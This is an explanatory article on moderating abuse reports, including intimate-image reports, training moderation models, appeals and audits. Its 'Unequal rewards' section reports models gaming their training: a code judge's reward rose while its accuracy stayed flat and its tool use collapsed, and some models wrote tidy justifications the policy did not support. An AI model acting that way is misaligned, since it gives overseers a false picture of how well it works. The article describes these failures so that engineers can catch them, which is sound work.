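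Chance alone could easily have changed the count of forty to 28 or 52, and the estimate to 560 or 1,040. Rare types of report may not appear in the sample at all, so the platform should recheck them at a higher rate. It can do the same for doubtful cases, provided that it records each report's chance of selection, weights the report by one divided by that chance, and never sets the chance to zero. These weights are also a reason to keep the cost ratio out of the loss. Multiplying a weight of 20 by a cost ratio of nine gives 180, and a single careless recheck with that much weight could distort the whole model.

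A recheck also has to bring in new information, usually from the reporter, or the second reviewer will probably repeat the first one's mistake.

Good labels take a long time to produce. Liu and colleagues at Meta report that policy staff there label a few hundred examples, trainers spend a couple of months preparing expert reviewers, and those reviewers then produce a few hundred labels a week. In their experiments, reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat ordinary supervised training on tens of thousands, so a modest rechecked sample may be enough to train on. They also found that training on the 61 examples where a model's own repeated answers disagreed worked about as well as training on all 677. Platforms should be wary of selecting examples this way, because it leaves out cases that the model gets wrong every time, and some of those will be the confident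 false denials that the recheck was supposed to find.

### What the labels ask

The question that annotators answer can also shift the balance of mistakes. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) took 2,030 memes from a well-known test set that labels each meme as hateful or not. They added labels for incivility, meaning a rude or dismissive tone, and intolerance, meaning content that attacks groups or pluralism. About 13% of the memes were rude but tolerant, and 6% were polite but intolerant. They then trained two open models on the old label and on the new ones.

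| Model and label | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, hatefulness | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA, intolerance | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen, hatefulness | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen, intolerance | 36% | 9% |

The new labels seem to have cut misses by more than 20 points while raising false alarms by five to eight points. But each row tests a model against its own label, so the rows differ in what counts as an error as well as in training. For example, only 35% of the memes with political intolerance carried the old hateful label. When tested against the old label, training on the new labels left LLaVA's accuracy at 73% and lowered Qwen's from 77% to 75%. Some of the shift in errors may also come only from a change in threshold, since a model that misses 75% of harmful memes and flags 1% of harmless ones is plainly using a very strict one. The evidence is stronger for training on old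 and new labels together, which raised accuracy on the old label to 76% for LLaVA and 82% for Qwen.

For reports of abuse, this suggests replacing the single label "valid" with several. For Ruth's photograph, the labels might record whether it is intimate, whether the reporter is the person shown, and whether she agreed to its publication. An engineer can then see which question the model gets wrong. For example, the model might identify nudity perfectly but do no better than chance on consent, which a single label would hide.

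### Paired examples, and who should label them

The meme collection includes memes its designers called benign confounders, which a model can't classify from the picture or the text alone. A platform can build the same test for reports by keeping the photograph and caption fixed and changing only the context.

| What accompanies the same photograph | Label for an NCII report |
|---|---|
| Ruth states that she is the woman shown and never agreed to publication | Valid |
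| A stranger complains that the picture is indecent | Invalid on this evidence |
| Ruth makes her statement, but an authentic message shows that she agreed to this post | Invalid |
| Ruth makes her statement, and the message shows only that she agreed to send the picture privately | Valid |

A model that looks only at the photograph must give all four the same answer and get two wrong. It makes sense to give credit for a pair only when both answers are right, because a model that always says "valid" would otherwise earn half marks. The third row matters as much as the first because, without it, the model may learn to accept any confident statement, and anyone who can copy the wording could then get a picture removed.

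Labelling a real case requires evidence from the people involved, but the writers of constructed pairs can decide the facts themselves, which also avoids showing a victim's pictures to annotators. People who work with victims and people who have wrongly lost accounts should both check that the details are realistic, since each group will notice different omissions. For harassment, at least one labeller should know the language and the community well enough to recognise a veiled threat.

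General training doesn't replace that knowledge. In the meme study, two experts gave the same label to 88% to 90% of the memes, but each agreed with a trained non-expert on only 67% to 71%. Corrected for chance, agreement was roughly 0.78 between the experts and 0.4 between an expert and the non-expert, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Personality also affects labelling. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which annotators with a strong tendency to put themselves down labelled more messages harmful. LLMs could write the variants cheaply, but the same survey describes LLMs that cleaned up toxic language when they explained it, which removed the cues a model needs to learn.

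### Unequal rewards

Reinforcement learning has an LLM answer a case, scores the answer, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. An engineer who wants a cost ratio of 9 might write this reward table:

| | Uphold | Deny |
|---|---|---|
| Valid report | +1 | −9 |
| Invalid report | −1 | +1 |

On a valid report, the right answer earns 10 points more than the wrong one, and on an invalid report it earns 2 more, so the real ratio is 5. A model that maximised its average reward would therefore uphold a report when the probability that it is valid exceeds 2/12, or 17%, rather than 10%. Only the gap within each row affects the decision, so the simplest correction is to give every right answer a reward of zero. Elkan found a related error in the published costs for a well-known bank loan dataset, where the figures did not share a common baseline.

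Even with that correction, a model can score well without reading the reports. The table compares a model that upholds every report with the system from earlier examples, which misses 20% of valid reports and upholds 10% of invalid ones.

| Valid share of the training reports | Average reward, upholds everything | Average reward, 20% misses and 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.70 | −0.61 |
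| 50% | −0.50 | −0.95 |

On balanced data, the model that has learned nothing loses about half as many points. Its reward would have risen steadily during training, so a chart of the reward would wrongly suggest that the training had worked.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that judged computer programs developed a shortcut of this kind. In the training set, 85% of the programs were faulty, and the reward depended only on the verdict. The reward rose, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the model's tool calls fell from nearly five per program to less than one. The researchers then gave most of the reward for a rejection only if the model produced an input that made the program fail. Moderation has no such proof, and the nearest substitute is to reward the model for pointing to the statement or message in the file that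 meets each condition of the rule.

The unequal penalty can also cancel out. Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to the same case, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers uphold a valid report and two deny it. The adjusted rewards are +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one, whether the penalty is 9 or 1, because the division removes the scale. The ninefold penalty therefore has no effect if the reward depends only on the verdict. To preserve the penalty's effect, an engineer can leave out the division or multiply the resulting update by nine for valid reports. If all eight answers uphold, every adjusted reward is zero, so a model that upholds every report gets no signal to stop.

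Engineers can catch these failures by comparing the model's reward with what it would earn by upholding everything or denying everything. They should also track misses and false alarms separately on reports the model has never seen, including invalid ones unlike those in training. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a safety model that earned nearly perfect rewards in training but became less accurate on harmless test cases, because its harmless training examples resembled those from an earlier stage. The paired examples also help, since a model that ignores the context fails them.

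Shrinking written reasoning is another warning sign. At Meta, the reasoning fell from about 250 words to under 50 when only the verdict earned a reward, and *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) found the same drift towards empty reasoning in a model for hateful memes. Both teams added a reward for sufficient length. The Meta team also had a second LLM grade the reasoning against the policy, and with all of these rewards one model's recall rose from 58% to 71% and its precision from 43% to 54%. Even with longer reasoning, some of the trained models wrote tidy justifications that the policy didn't support, which matters if a platform sends those reasons to reporters and posters.

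When unequal rewards do take effect, they reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, sometimes by more. Deng and colleagues added a penalty for accepting a faulty program. On 630 hard programs, precision rose from 78% to 81% and recall fell from 77% to 63%. That works out to 15 fewer wrongful acceptances and 29 more wrongful rejections, so the penalty was worthwhile only if a wrongful acceptance was at least about twice as bad as a wrongful rejection. The researchers left the penalty out of their final model.

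Yang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization*, let the penalties adjust themselves. Their reward for labelling a harmful video is

*TP* / (*TP* + *α* × *FP* + *β* × *FN*),

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of correct labels, false alarms and misses. The engineer chooses a target ratio of misses to false alarms. During training, a controller compares recent mistakes with the target and raises *β* if there are too many misses, or *α* if there are too many false alarms, keeping their sum at 2. Each type of harm can have its own target. Yang and colleagues report that this steers the balance reliably, both overall and by category. But the target concerns the number of mistakes, which the cost ratio alone doesn't determine. A platform would have to work out the best threshold first and read the target from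 the results.

*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for emergency medicine with a larger penalty for rating a patient's urgency too low than too high. The penalty grows with the number of levels between the model's rating and the correct one. The model can also defer a case to a person. Because it could avoid every penalty by deferring every case, *CRS-Triage* adds another penalty when the model's average confidence falls below a target.

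No published experiment seems to have trained an LLM with unequal error costs on real abuse reports, including the reporter's statement, and then measured both kinds of mistake against rechecked outcomes. The existing evidence comes from studies of computer programs, videos, memes and patients. Meta's three tasks are the closest, but the team describes them as classifying content and accounts, not complaints, and did not set out to penalize one mistake more than the other. Until someone runs that experiment, it is safer to train the model to give accurate probabilities and use the cost ratio to set the decision threshold.

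### Models that read the policy when they judge

A platform can avoid much of this training by giving a model the rules when it makes each decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a pair of open-weight models that take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with reasoning. If the platform changes its rule on near-nudity, it edits the policy and needs no new labels. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples could still do better.

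A written policy rarely covers every hard case, so some systems also look up lessons from earlier cases. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, tested this on 1,500 items based on the work of a live safety filter for LLMs. They first extracted more than 105,000 short rules from about 300,000 labelled examples. Each rule describes when it applies, what models tend to get wrong and what to do instead. For each new item, the system retrieved the ten rules that seemed most relevant and added them to the prompt.

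| Rules in the prompt | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| Random rules | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| One short summary for every item | 5.3% | 5.2% |
| Ten retrieved rules | 1.2% | 7.1% |

Retrieval helped most with naming the exact type of harm. The share of items with a completely correct category rose from 47% to 82%, then fell to 79% with 30 rules. For the simpler choice between upholding and denying a report, the better method depends on the cost ratio. If these error rates carry over to the earlier example, retrieved rules beat the short summary at ratios above about 1.1 in the normal week, when 30% of reports are valid, and above 8.8 in the flood, when 5% are valid. A platform would then use retrieval in both weeks for removing intimate images, where the ratio is 11. For bans, where the ratio is 1.5, it would use retrieval in the normal week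 and the summary during the flood.

Some of the extra false alarms came from rules that nearly fitted the message. One user described crying at a desk while nobody noticed. The model without rules correctly treated this as ordinary sadness, but the model with rules flagged it because the system had retrieved rules about mental-health risk that mentioned loneliness. It also labelled as discrimination a question about whether a poor family background affects dating, because a rule about insults to groups was too broad. In a system for harassment reports, a rule such as "repeated messages after a breakup are harassment" could wrongly flag messages between two parents arranging to collect their children.

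Rules therefore need exceptions as well as triggers, and paired examples are a good way to find missing exceptions. A rule that applies to both the valid and the invalid version of a case is too broad. The platform should also check where each rule came from, because software that extracts rules from past decisions will turn a habit of wrongly denying reports like Ruth's into a rule that the model follows in every similar case. Extracting rules only from rechecked decisions prevents this, though it leaves far fewer than 300,000 examples to learn from.

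## Handling appeals from reporters and from posters

Ruth can appeal if the platform denies her report, and her former boyfriend can appeal if it removes the photograph. In both appeals, a reviewer decides again whether her report is valid, but a mistake does different harm in each. Wrongly refusing Ruth's appeal leaves the photograph online, while wrongly granting his puts it back online after the platform has told her it was gone.

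The fallible reviewer from the escalation example misses 10% of valid reports and wrongly upholds 5% of invalid ones. In a hypothetical case, this reviewer handles appeals from 200 reporters and 200 posters against decisions about intimate images. The first decision was wrong for 30% of each group, and a false denial does 11 times as much harm as a false approval.

| | Reporters contest denials | Posters contest removals |
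|---|---|---|
| First decisions that were wrong | 60 | 60 |
| Mistakes the reviewer corrects | 54 | 57 |
| New mistakes the reviewer makes | 7 | 14 |
| Harm prevented | 594 | 57 |
| Harm added | 7 | 154 |

The reviewer helps reporters a great deal, but hearing posters' appeals does more harm than good because the reviewer restores pictures of 14 victims. Hearing those appeals would do more good than harm only if the reviewer missed fewer than 3.7% of valid reports.

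Posters still need an appeal, since 60 of them wrongly lost a picture. But the platform should restore an intimate image only on strong evidence. Under the threshold formula, at a ratio of 11, the probability that the report was valid has to fall below 8.3%. For a ban, where the ratio was 1.5, it only has to fall below 40%, and the same reviewer would prevent 57 units of harm while adding 21. If the former boyfriend casts real doubt on Ruth's report, he may therefore get his account back while the photograph stays down.

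### What a second review needs

Like the rechecks used for training, an appeal needs new information. Ruth can add that she is the woman in the picture. Her former boyfriend can add a message in which she seems to agree to the post. The platform should then ask her about the message, because she may have agreed only to send him the picture privately.

*Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes an LLM system for appeals in online retail and gives a rough idea of the work involved. In 27 test cases, successful appeals took an average of 4.89 investigative steps and the others took 2.00. The sample is tiny, and reviewers may investigate further once a case looks doubtful, but rerunning the original check involves none of these steps.

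Appeals should also go to a different reviewer from the first, though this helps only to a limited extent inside a company. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that a platform's second review uses the same policy, training and tools as its first. A platform that reverses a decision is therefore admitting a mistake under its own rules, but a rejected appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was right.

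People can't answer an accusation unless they know what it is. In a public comment on the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Levi Beers described losing a Facebook account he had used for years. Meta refused his appeal without giving him a clear explanation or a case number. He could only guess that the cause was an advocacy group he used to run, defunct since about 2018. Eder, Russo and colleagues argue in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that reasons are also useful after the decision, because they help the losing side decide whether to go to court and help the platform see which rules it applies inconsistently.

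The deadline for answering an appeal should depend on who suffers during the wait. Reviewers should answer within hours if a reported intimate image is still visible, and within days if a shop has been banned. A poster who wants a holiday picture restored can wait a week.

### Two Oversight Board decisions from June 2026

The friend who reported the AI-generated video of a woman in a tight dress got a human review only by going to the Oversight Board. The Board ordered the video's removal on 23 June 2026, about nine months after the user posted it. It objected that Meta had treated the woman's silence as evidence that she wasn't real. It also rejected Meta's compromise of showing the video only to adults, because the harm comes from people sharing and watching it.

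To prevent similar failures, the Oversight Board asked Meta to add a separate category for AI-generated sexualised impersonation to its report and appeal forms. At the time, Meta's specialised form for intimate images was open only to residents of Texas and Florida. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, went further in its comment to the Board and asked Meta to stop closing such reports automatically and to set a time limit for specialists to review them.

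Meta agreed to remove the video within seven days, but its September response to the wider recommendations was less receptive. It said it was assessing the feasibility of the new category and of reports by trusted friends. It said the third proposal, to count AI-generated sexualised impersonation as a sign of non-consent, was not "operationally feasible", partly because people may willingly share AI images of themselves. The Board's proposal covers only impersonation, so in principle it shouldn't affect those images, but a reviewer may not know who is posting. An appeal with evidence from both sides could resolve that difficulty.

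The other decision, published on 4 June, concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted on them only after she complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed a different post, which called her a "whore". After the second, it found the threats and permanently banned the account. The Oversight Board upheld the ban, but noted that a target without such contacts would have had no recourse.

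The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account holder, since earlier action might have given him a chance to change. Instagram had restricted the account ten times, but each restriction only stopped it from broadcasting live, and Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The Board suggested a read-only period, which would do far less harm than a ban if the platform turned out to be wrong.

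Meta referred this case about a poster's punishment to the Board, which received no statement from him. The Board's present charter doesn't allow it to hear appeals from banned users, though more than 750 people commented on this case. The Board announced a second ban case on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). A human reviewer had banned an Instagram account that used Romanian fascist leaders as its profile picture. The owner did not appeal, and Meta again referred the decision. The Board has not yet decided a case in which a banned user argues that Meta was wrong.

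### How often platforms reverse themselves

Platforms handle most appeals internally. In the first two years of the DSA's complaint system, users contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when, by Maynard's count, the largest platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a disclosed outcome. Reversal rates varied greatly around that average.

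| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

The shopping services probably restore many product listings after a second review, which has little to do with abuse. YouTube's low rate is harder to interpret. It also imposed nearly all the suspensions for unfounded complaints, so it may receive unusually many appeals without merit, or it may be unusually strict in reviewing them. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no outcomes. Maynard's totals also don't separate reporters from posters, so they can't show whose appeals are treated more favorably.

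### What an outside body found

Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body, though only about one in 3,000 does, by Maynard's figures. One of the busiest of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff judge whether the platform followed its own rules. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

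| What the platform had done | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left reported content up | Nearly 5,000 | About 2,160 | 63% |
| Removed content | About 2,000 | About 590 | 52% |
| Suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Most cases in the first row concern hate speech. The Centre overturned 70% of the 1,433 decisions to leave up content that users had reported as hate speech. Without those cases, the row's overturn rate falls from 63% to just under half. Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied more than 1,000 of the row's cases, and they presumably chose ones they expected to win.

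The results for harassment look quite different. The Centre overturned 29 of 79 decisions to leave reported harassment up (37%) and 17 of 40 decisions to remove it (43%), so the platforms won most disputes of both kinds. Only 18 reviewed cases concerned nudity or sexual content that a platform had left up, and the Centre doesn't accept disputes about impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. We can therefore learn little from its figures about reporters like Ruth, and many of the people with the most distressing bans can't use it.

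In another 7,378 cases, 72% of all its decisions, the Centre never saw the content. It asks the platform for the material and, if nothing arrives within 30 days, may decide for the user by default. It can follow the user's link to a post that is still online, but it can't see what a platform has taken down. By subtraction, about 5,000 of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension disputes. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the content, sent the user's profile description instead, or argued that the law didn't cover bans for repeated violations.

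When a user wins by default, nobody has judged the case, the decision doesn't bind the platform, and the user learns nothing about what went wrong. Defaults also inflate the success rate. Users won 59% of the cases the Centre reviewed, but 88% if defaults count as wins. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review.

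The Commission reported that outside bodies overturned 52% of closed cases in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Maynard found that 85.5% of decisions went against the platform, and wondered whether stronger cases were reaching these bodies or platforms were too lenient with themselves. Default decisions probably explain much of the difference. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and nearly all of those end in a default.

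The Centre took 65 days on average to decide. A banned shop might survive that wait, but on the rough curve used earlier, a photograph that stays up for 65 days has had about 96% of its views. It is quicker to send the user's explanation to the platform first and ask it to reconsider. More than a third of User Rights' completed cases ended this way, though the share was over half at one platform and around 2% at another.

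Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee that the platform will act on the decision. A Czech photographer whose artistic nude Facebook had wrongly removed filed a dispute in December 2025 and got the picture back in March. But after a Champions League match, the Centre ruled against Meta on all 20 racist posts it reviewed, and several stayed on Instagram. Platforms don't consistently tell the Centre whether they have followed its decisions, so it can't publish a compliance rate. Of more than 1,000 decisions it sent out in the three campaign groups' cases, it knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. User Rights does track what happens to the content, which ended up as the body had recommended in about 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Two of the article's five authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that the system works, but that hardly explains such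 a large gap between platforms.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate covers only contested decisions, and people who believe they have a good case are more likely to appeal. These figures therefore do not show that platforms get more than half of all their decisions wrong. Suppose three platforms each remove 1,000 posts and get 100 of the removals wrong.

| | Difficult appeal form | One-tap appeal | One-tap appeal, weak review |
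|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed posters who appeal | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Rightly removed posters who appeal | 45 | 360 | 360 |
| Removals overturned | 50 | 80 | 40 |
| Overturn rate | 53% | 18% | 9% |

All three platforms have an error rate of 10%. Judged by the share of appeals that succeed, the platform with the difficult form looks worst, although its reviewers correct every mistake they see. The third platform looks best because its reviewers miss half of the mistakes in the appeals they review. A company could lower its share of successful appeals by making it easier for people with no case to appeal, or by rejecting more valid appeals.

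The share of all removals that are mistaken can be much lower than the share overturned on appeal. In January 2025, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes, as SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts. Appeals Centre Europe later overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed. Both figures could be accurate, even for the same period, because very few people take a removal to an outside body.

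For the same reason, the gap between 63% and 52% doesn't show that platforms err more often by leaving content up than by removing it. Campaign groups brought roughly half of the cases behind the 63% figure, while a photographer or a shop owner typically brings only one. Reversals can at least set a minimum for the number of mistakes, if the second review is sound.

### When software hears the appeal

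In 2026 many banned Meta users complained that they had appealed to a machine. Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts on 24 September. SmarterArticles, drawing on The Canadian Press and CBC News, reports that within minutes of appealing she learned that her case was closed and she couldn't appeal again. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she thought included human support, but reached another chatbot, which closed her ticket.

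The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) relays two cases reported by the New York Times. Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud in March and refused their appeal a week later. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the FTC and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success until the Times stepped in. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* describes how Meta's AI suspended a local Brazilian newspaper's page, which had 45,000 followers, over three job advertisements. AAP's *Why small business is fighting back against Meta bans* describes an Australian business owner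 who spent six months asking for help before Meta confirmed her ban under its child exploitation rules.

These experiences are hard to reconcile with Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which states that expert teams make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. A refusal within minutes suggests that no expert team reviewed the appeal, but speed alone doesn't prove it. Meta has not explained what happened to Ault. She suspects a hacker, and nobody outside Meta knows whether she broke a rule.

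Meta also said that its older tools, not its new AI, had banned the five accounts that the New York Times asked about. That may mean the new AI didn't make the original mistakes, but the appeals should have caught them whichever tool was at fault. When Meta restores an account after a journalist's email, the facts are usually the same as they were during the failed appeal, but somebody has now examined them.

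Newspaper cases can't show how common this is, because journalists choose striking examples. A petition for human review drew 60,000 signatures, but that is a better measure of anger than of wrongful bans. Still, the Oversight Board heard much the same from its commenters, and concluded that an appeal against a ban isn't effective if the company runs "the same decision through the same automated process" with the same inputs.

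### Why a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

Sending appeals to a different model helps less if both models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses 20% of valid reports. The first denies 200 of 1,000 valid reports, and all 200 reporters appeal to the second. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the second denies 40 of the appeals and 160 people get help. If the second model tends to miss the same reports, it might deny 160, and only 40 people get help. Its overall miss rate can still be 20%, if it would also have denied 40 of the 800 reports that the first model upheld. An ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish the two situations, so the platform has to test the appeal model on cases that the first model got wrong.

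*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer, share an architecture or are individually accurate. More accurate models may therefore catch fewer of each other's mistakes than you would expect from their scores.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but voting didn't reliably identify which one.

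Even a different kind of software may not be independent enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when the researchers warned them that the model tended to read criteria too literally. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. None of these experiments used abuse reports, so the overlap in errors on a real platform could be larger or smaller.

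Having LLMs argue both sides of an appeal might expose some mistakes. Kath and colleagues describe systems in which one LLM acts as prosecutor, another as defender and a third as judge, and cite research in which this improved decisions on ambiguous content. But if all three are copies of one model, they may miss the same mistakes. New evidence is a better safeguard than a new model because it can change the decision even when the same model judges the appeal.

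### AI review with human sign-off

An LLM can still do much of the work on an appeal, such as translating statements, searching a long account history, checking each condition of the rule and drafting the reasons, while a person makes the decision. As with escalated reports, that person should record an initial judgment, based on the appellant's own words, before seeing the LLM's recommendation. Someone who approves a hundred bans an hour from summaries provides little independent review.

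Having a person review every appeal would not take an absurd number of staff, although companies often cite the volume of cases as the reason for automating them. If a person spent five minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's count, the work would take about 3.8 million hours, or roughly 4,200 people working 900 hours each per half-year. That total covers all the platforms that disclosed outcomes, and Facebook alone reported 15,000 reviewers in 2023. If an LLM prepared the cases and cut the time to two minutes each, about 1,700 people could do it. A platform would want to divide the time unevenly, because a contested ban needs more than five minutes and most product listings need less.

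Where the law allows it, platforms can also use the relative harm of each kind of error to determine which decisions a person must approve. An LLM could provisionally grant Ruth's appeal and hide the photograph at once, because a mistake would only leave the poster without one picture for a few days. A person should give approval before the platform restores an intimate image or refuses to reopen a banned account, because mistakes in those decisions do the most damage. In the EU, the DSA forbids fully automated decisions on complaints, so staff would also have to supervise the easy cases.

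## Auditing the system for both kinds of mistake

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests. To find the rest, an auditor has to send in test reports or recheck decisions that nobody appealed.

### Test reports on X

An auditor who files a test report knows the right answer before the platform decides. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers used an AI model to make nude pictures of five women who don't exist, then opened ten accounts and posted all five pictures from each. The 50 posts had popular pornography hashtags and no captions. The researchers waited at least ten days, in case X removed any of the posts unprompted, and then filed 50 separate reports in the women's names.

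Half of the reports went through X's form for non-consensual nudity, with a message saying that the picture showed the reporter and that she didn't consent to the post. The other half went through the copyright form, with a link to the original and a message saying that the reporter owned the picture.

| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
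| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours | Still up after three weeks |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Notice to the poster | An email with the full complaint | None |

X's own policy at the time called for the immediate and permanent suspension of anyone who was the first to post NCII.

The copyright form worked, but when a victim uses it, X passes her full name and street address to the poster, who may be the person she is hiding from. Only the copyright owner can use the form, and that is normally the photographer, so Ruth couldn't use it if her former boyfriend took her picture. In a pretest, X removed only the copy the researchers reported and left up duplicates, even on the same account.

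Fifty posts are a small sample, and the reports probably weren't independent. X removed all the copies of any one picture within minutes of one another, so it may have made only five decisions on the reports from each form. If all 25 failed NCII reports were independent, a true success rate above about 11% would be unlikely, but five independent failures are compatible with a rate as high as 45%. Even with only five decisions per form, a split of five successes to none would arise by chance less than once in 100 tries. The experiment therefore shows that the two forms led to very different results, but not that X ignored every NCII report.

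The forms also differed in ways unrelated to the law. The nudity form required official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have, and a reviewer could have rejected the reports for lacking it. But X never replied to the reports, although it had asked for more details when the researchers tested a copyright notice that was too short.

Li and colleagues filed no false NCII reports, so they didn't measure false approvals on that form. X might approve such reports, since in the copyright half of the study it removed 25 pictures and suspended five accounts at the request of five invented people with random addresses.

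The method itself raises ethical problems. The university's review board classified the study as "not regulated" because it involved no human subjects, and the researchers concluded that such boards offer limited guidance for this kind of work. They checked every face with facial-recognition software and reverse image searches to make sure it didn't resemble a real woman. They did nothing to attract viewers, and the average post got eight views. They also chose X over Reddit because Reddit's volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures. But the models that make such pictures are often trained on photographs of people who never agreed to it, and the researchers used a legal process for something it wasn't designed to do when they filed the copyright notices.

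All this happened in 2024, when no federal law required platforms to remove NCII. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Li said in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026), an article from the University of Michigan. That reading is plausible, and X's menu now has an option for requests under the Take It Down Act, which could be tested against the copyright form. Nobody seems to have published such a test since the removal duty took effect in May 2026. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* reviewed reporting forms but not removals. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that all the major platforms have set up a process, but advocates still can't see how they decide what to remove.

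Repeating the test exactly would be less informative now, because a valid request under the Act must come from the person in the image or her representative. A platform that ignored a request from an invented woman would break no law, and volunteers couldn't truthfully sign a statement that they hadn't consented. Organisations that file requests for real victims could instead record, with the victims' permission, when they sent each request and when the platform removed each image. To test for false approvals, volunteers could post pictures of themselves that the rules allow, and a colleague could report the pictures as indecent without lying about consent.

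### Sampling the denied reports

Outsiders can send a platform a few dozen test reports. The platform can learn far more by rechecking a random sample of its denials, the same way it would to get training labels.

Suppose the platform samples 3,000 denied reports and finds that 30 of them, or 1%, were valid. The standard error, which measures how much that figure would vary by chance from sample to sample, is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 3,000), or about 0.18 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. For every million denied reports, the platform would have wrongly turned away roughly 6,400 to 13,600 people, if each filed one report.

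*Accounting for Trust and Safety* warns that this simple kind of interval is unreliable for rates close to 0% or 100%. Wilson's formula, which handles such rates better, gives 7,000 to 14,200 people.

Even if only 1% of denials are wrong, the platform may be denying a much larger share of valid reports. If it also upheld 100,000 reports, 90,000 of them correctly, it received about 100,000 valid reports and denied 10,000 of them. Its miss rate is then 10%, or between about 7% and 14% given the uncertainty in the sample.

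A single sample can also hide a serious problem with one type of report. If only 200 of the 3,000 sampled denials concern NCII and two of those prove valid, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If none prove valid, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The platform therefore needs a separate sample for each type of report it cares about and for each major language. Halving the width of a range like these takes about four times as many cases.

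Rechecking has to be much more accurate than ordinary review. The reviewer from earlier sections, who misses 10% of valid reports and wrongly upholds 5% of invalid ones, would find 27 of the 30 wrongly denied reports in the sample. The same reviewer would also label about 149 of the 2,970 correctly denied reports valid, so the platform would put its rate of wrong denials at 5.9% instead of 1%. If the platform counts a denial as wrong only when two such reviewers independently agree, the total falls to about 32. This is close to the true total of 30, partly because the reviewers' two kinds of mistakes happen to cancel out. Asking the reporter for the missing facts would help more than adding a third reviewer.

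The sample should include reports that expired before anyone read them, but no sample can include people who gave up on the form.

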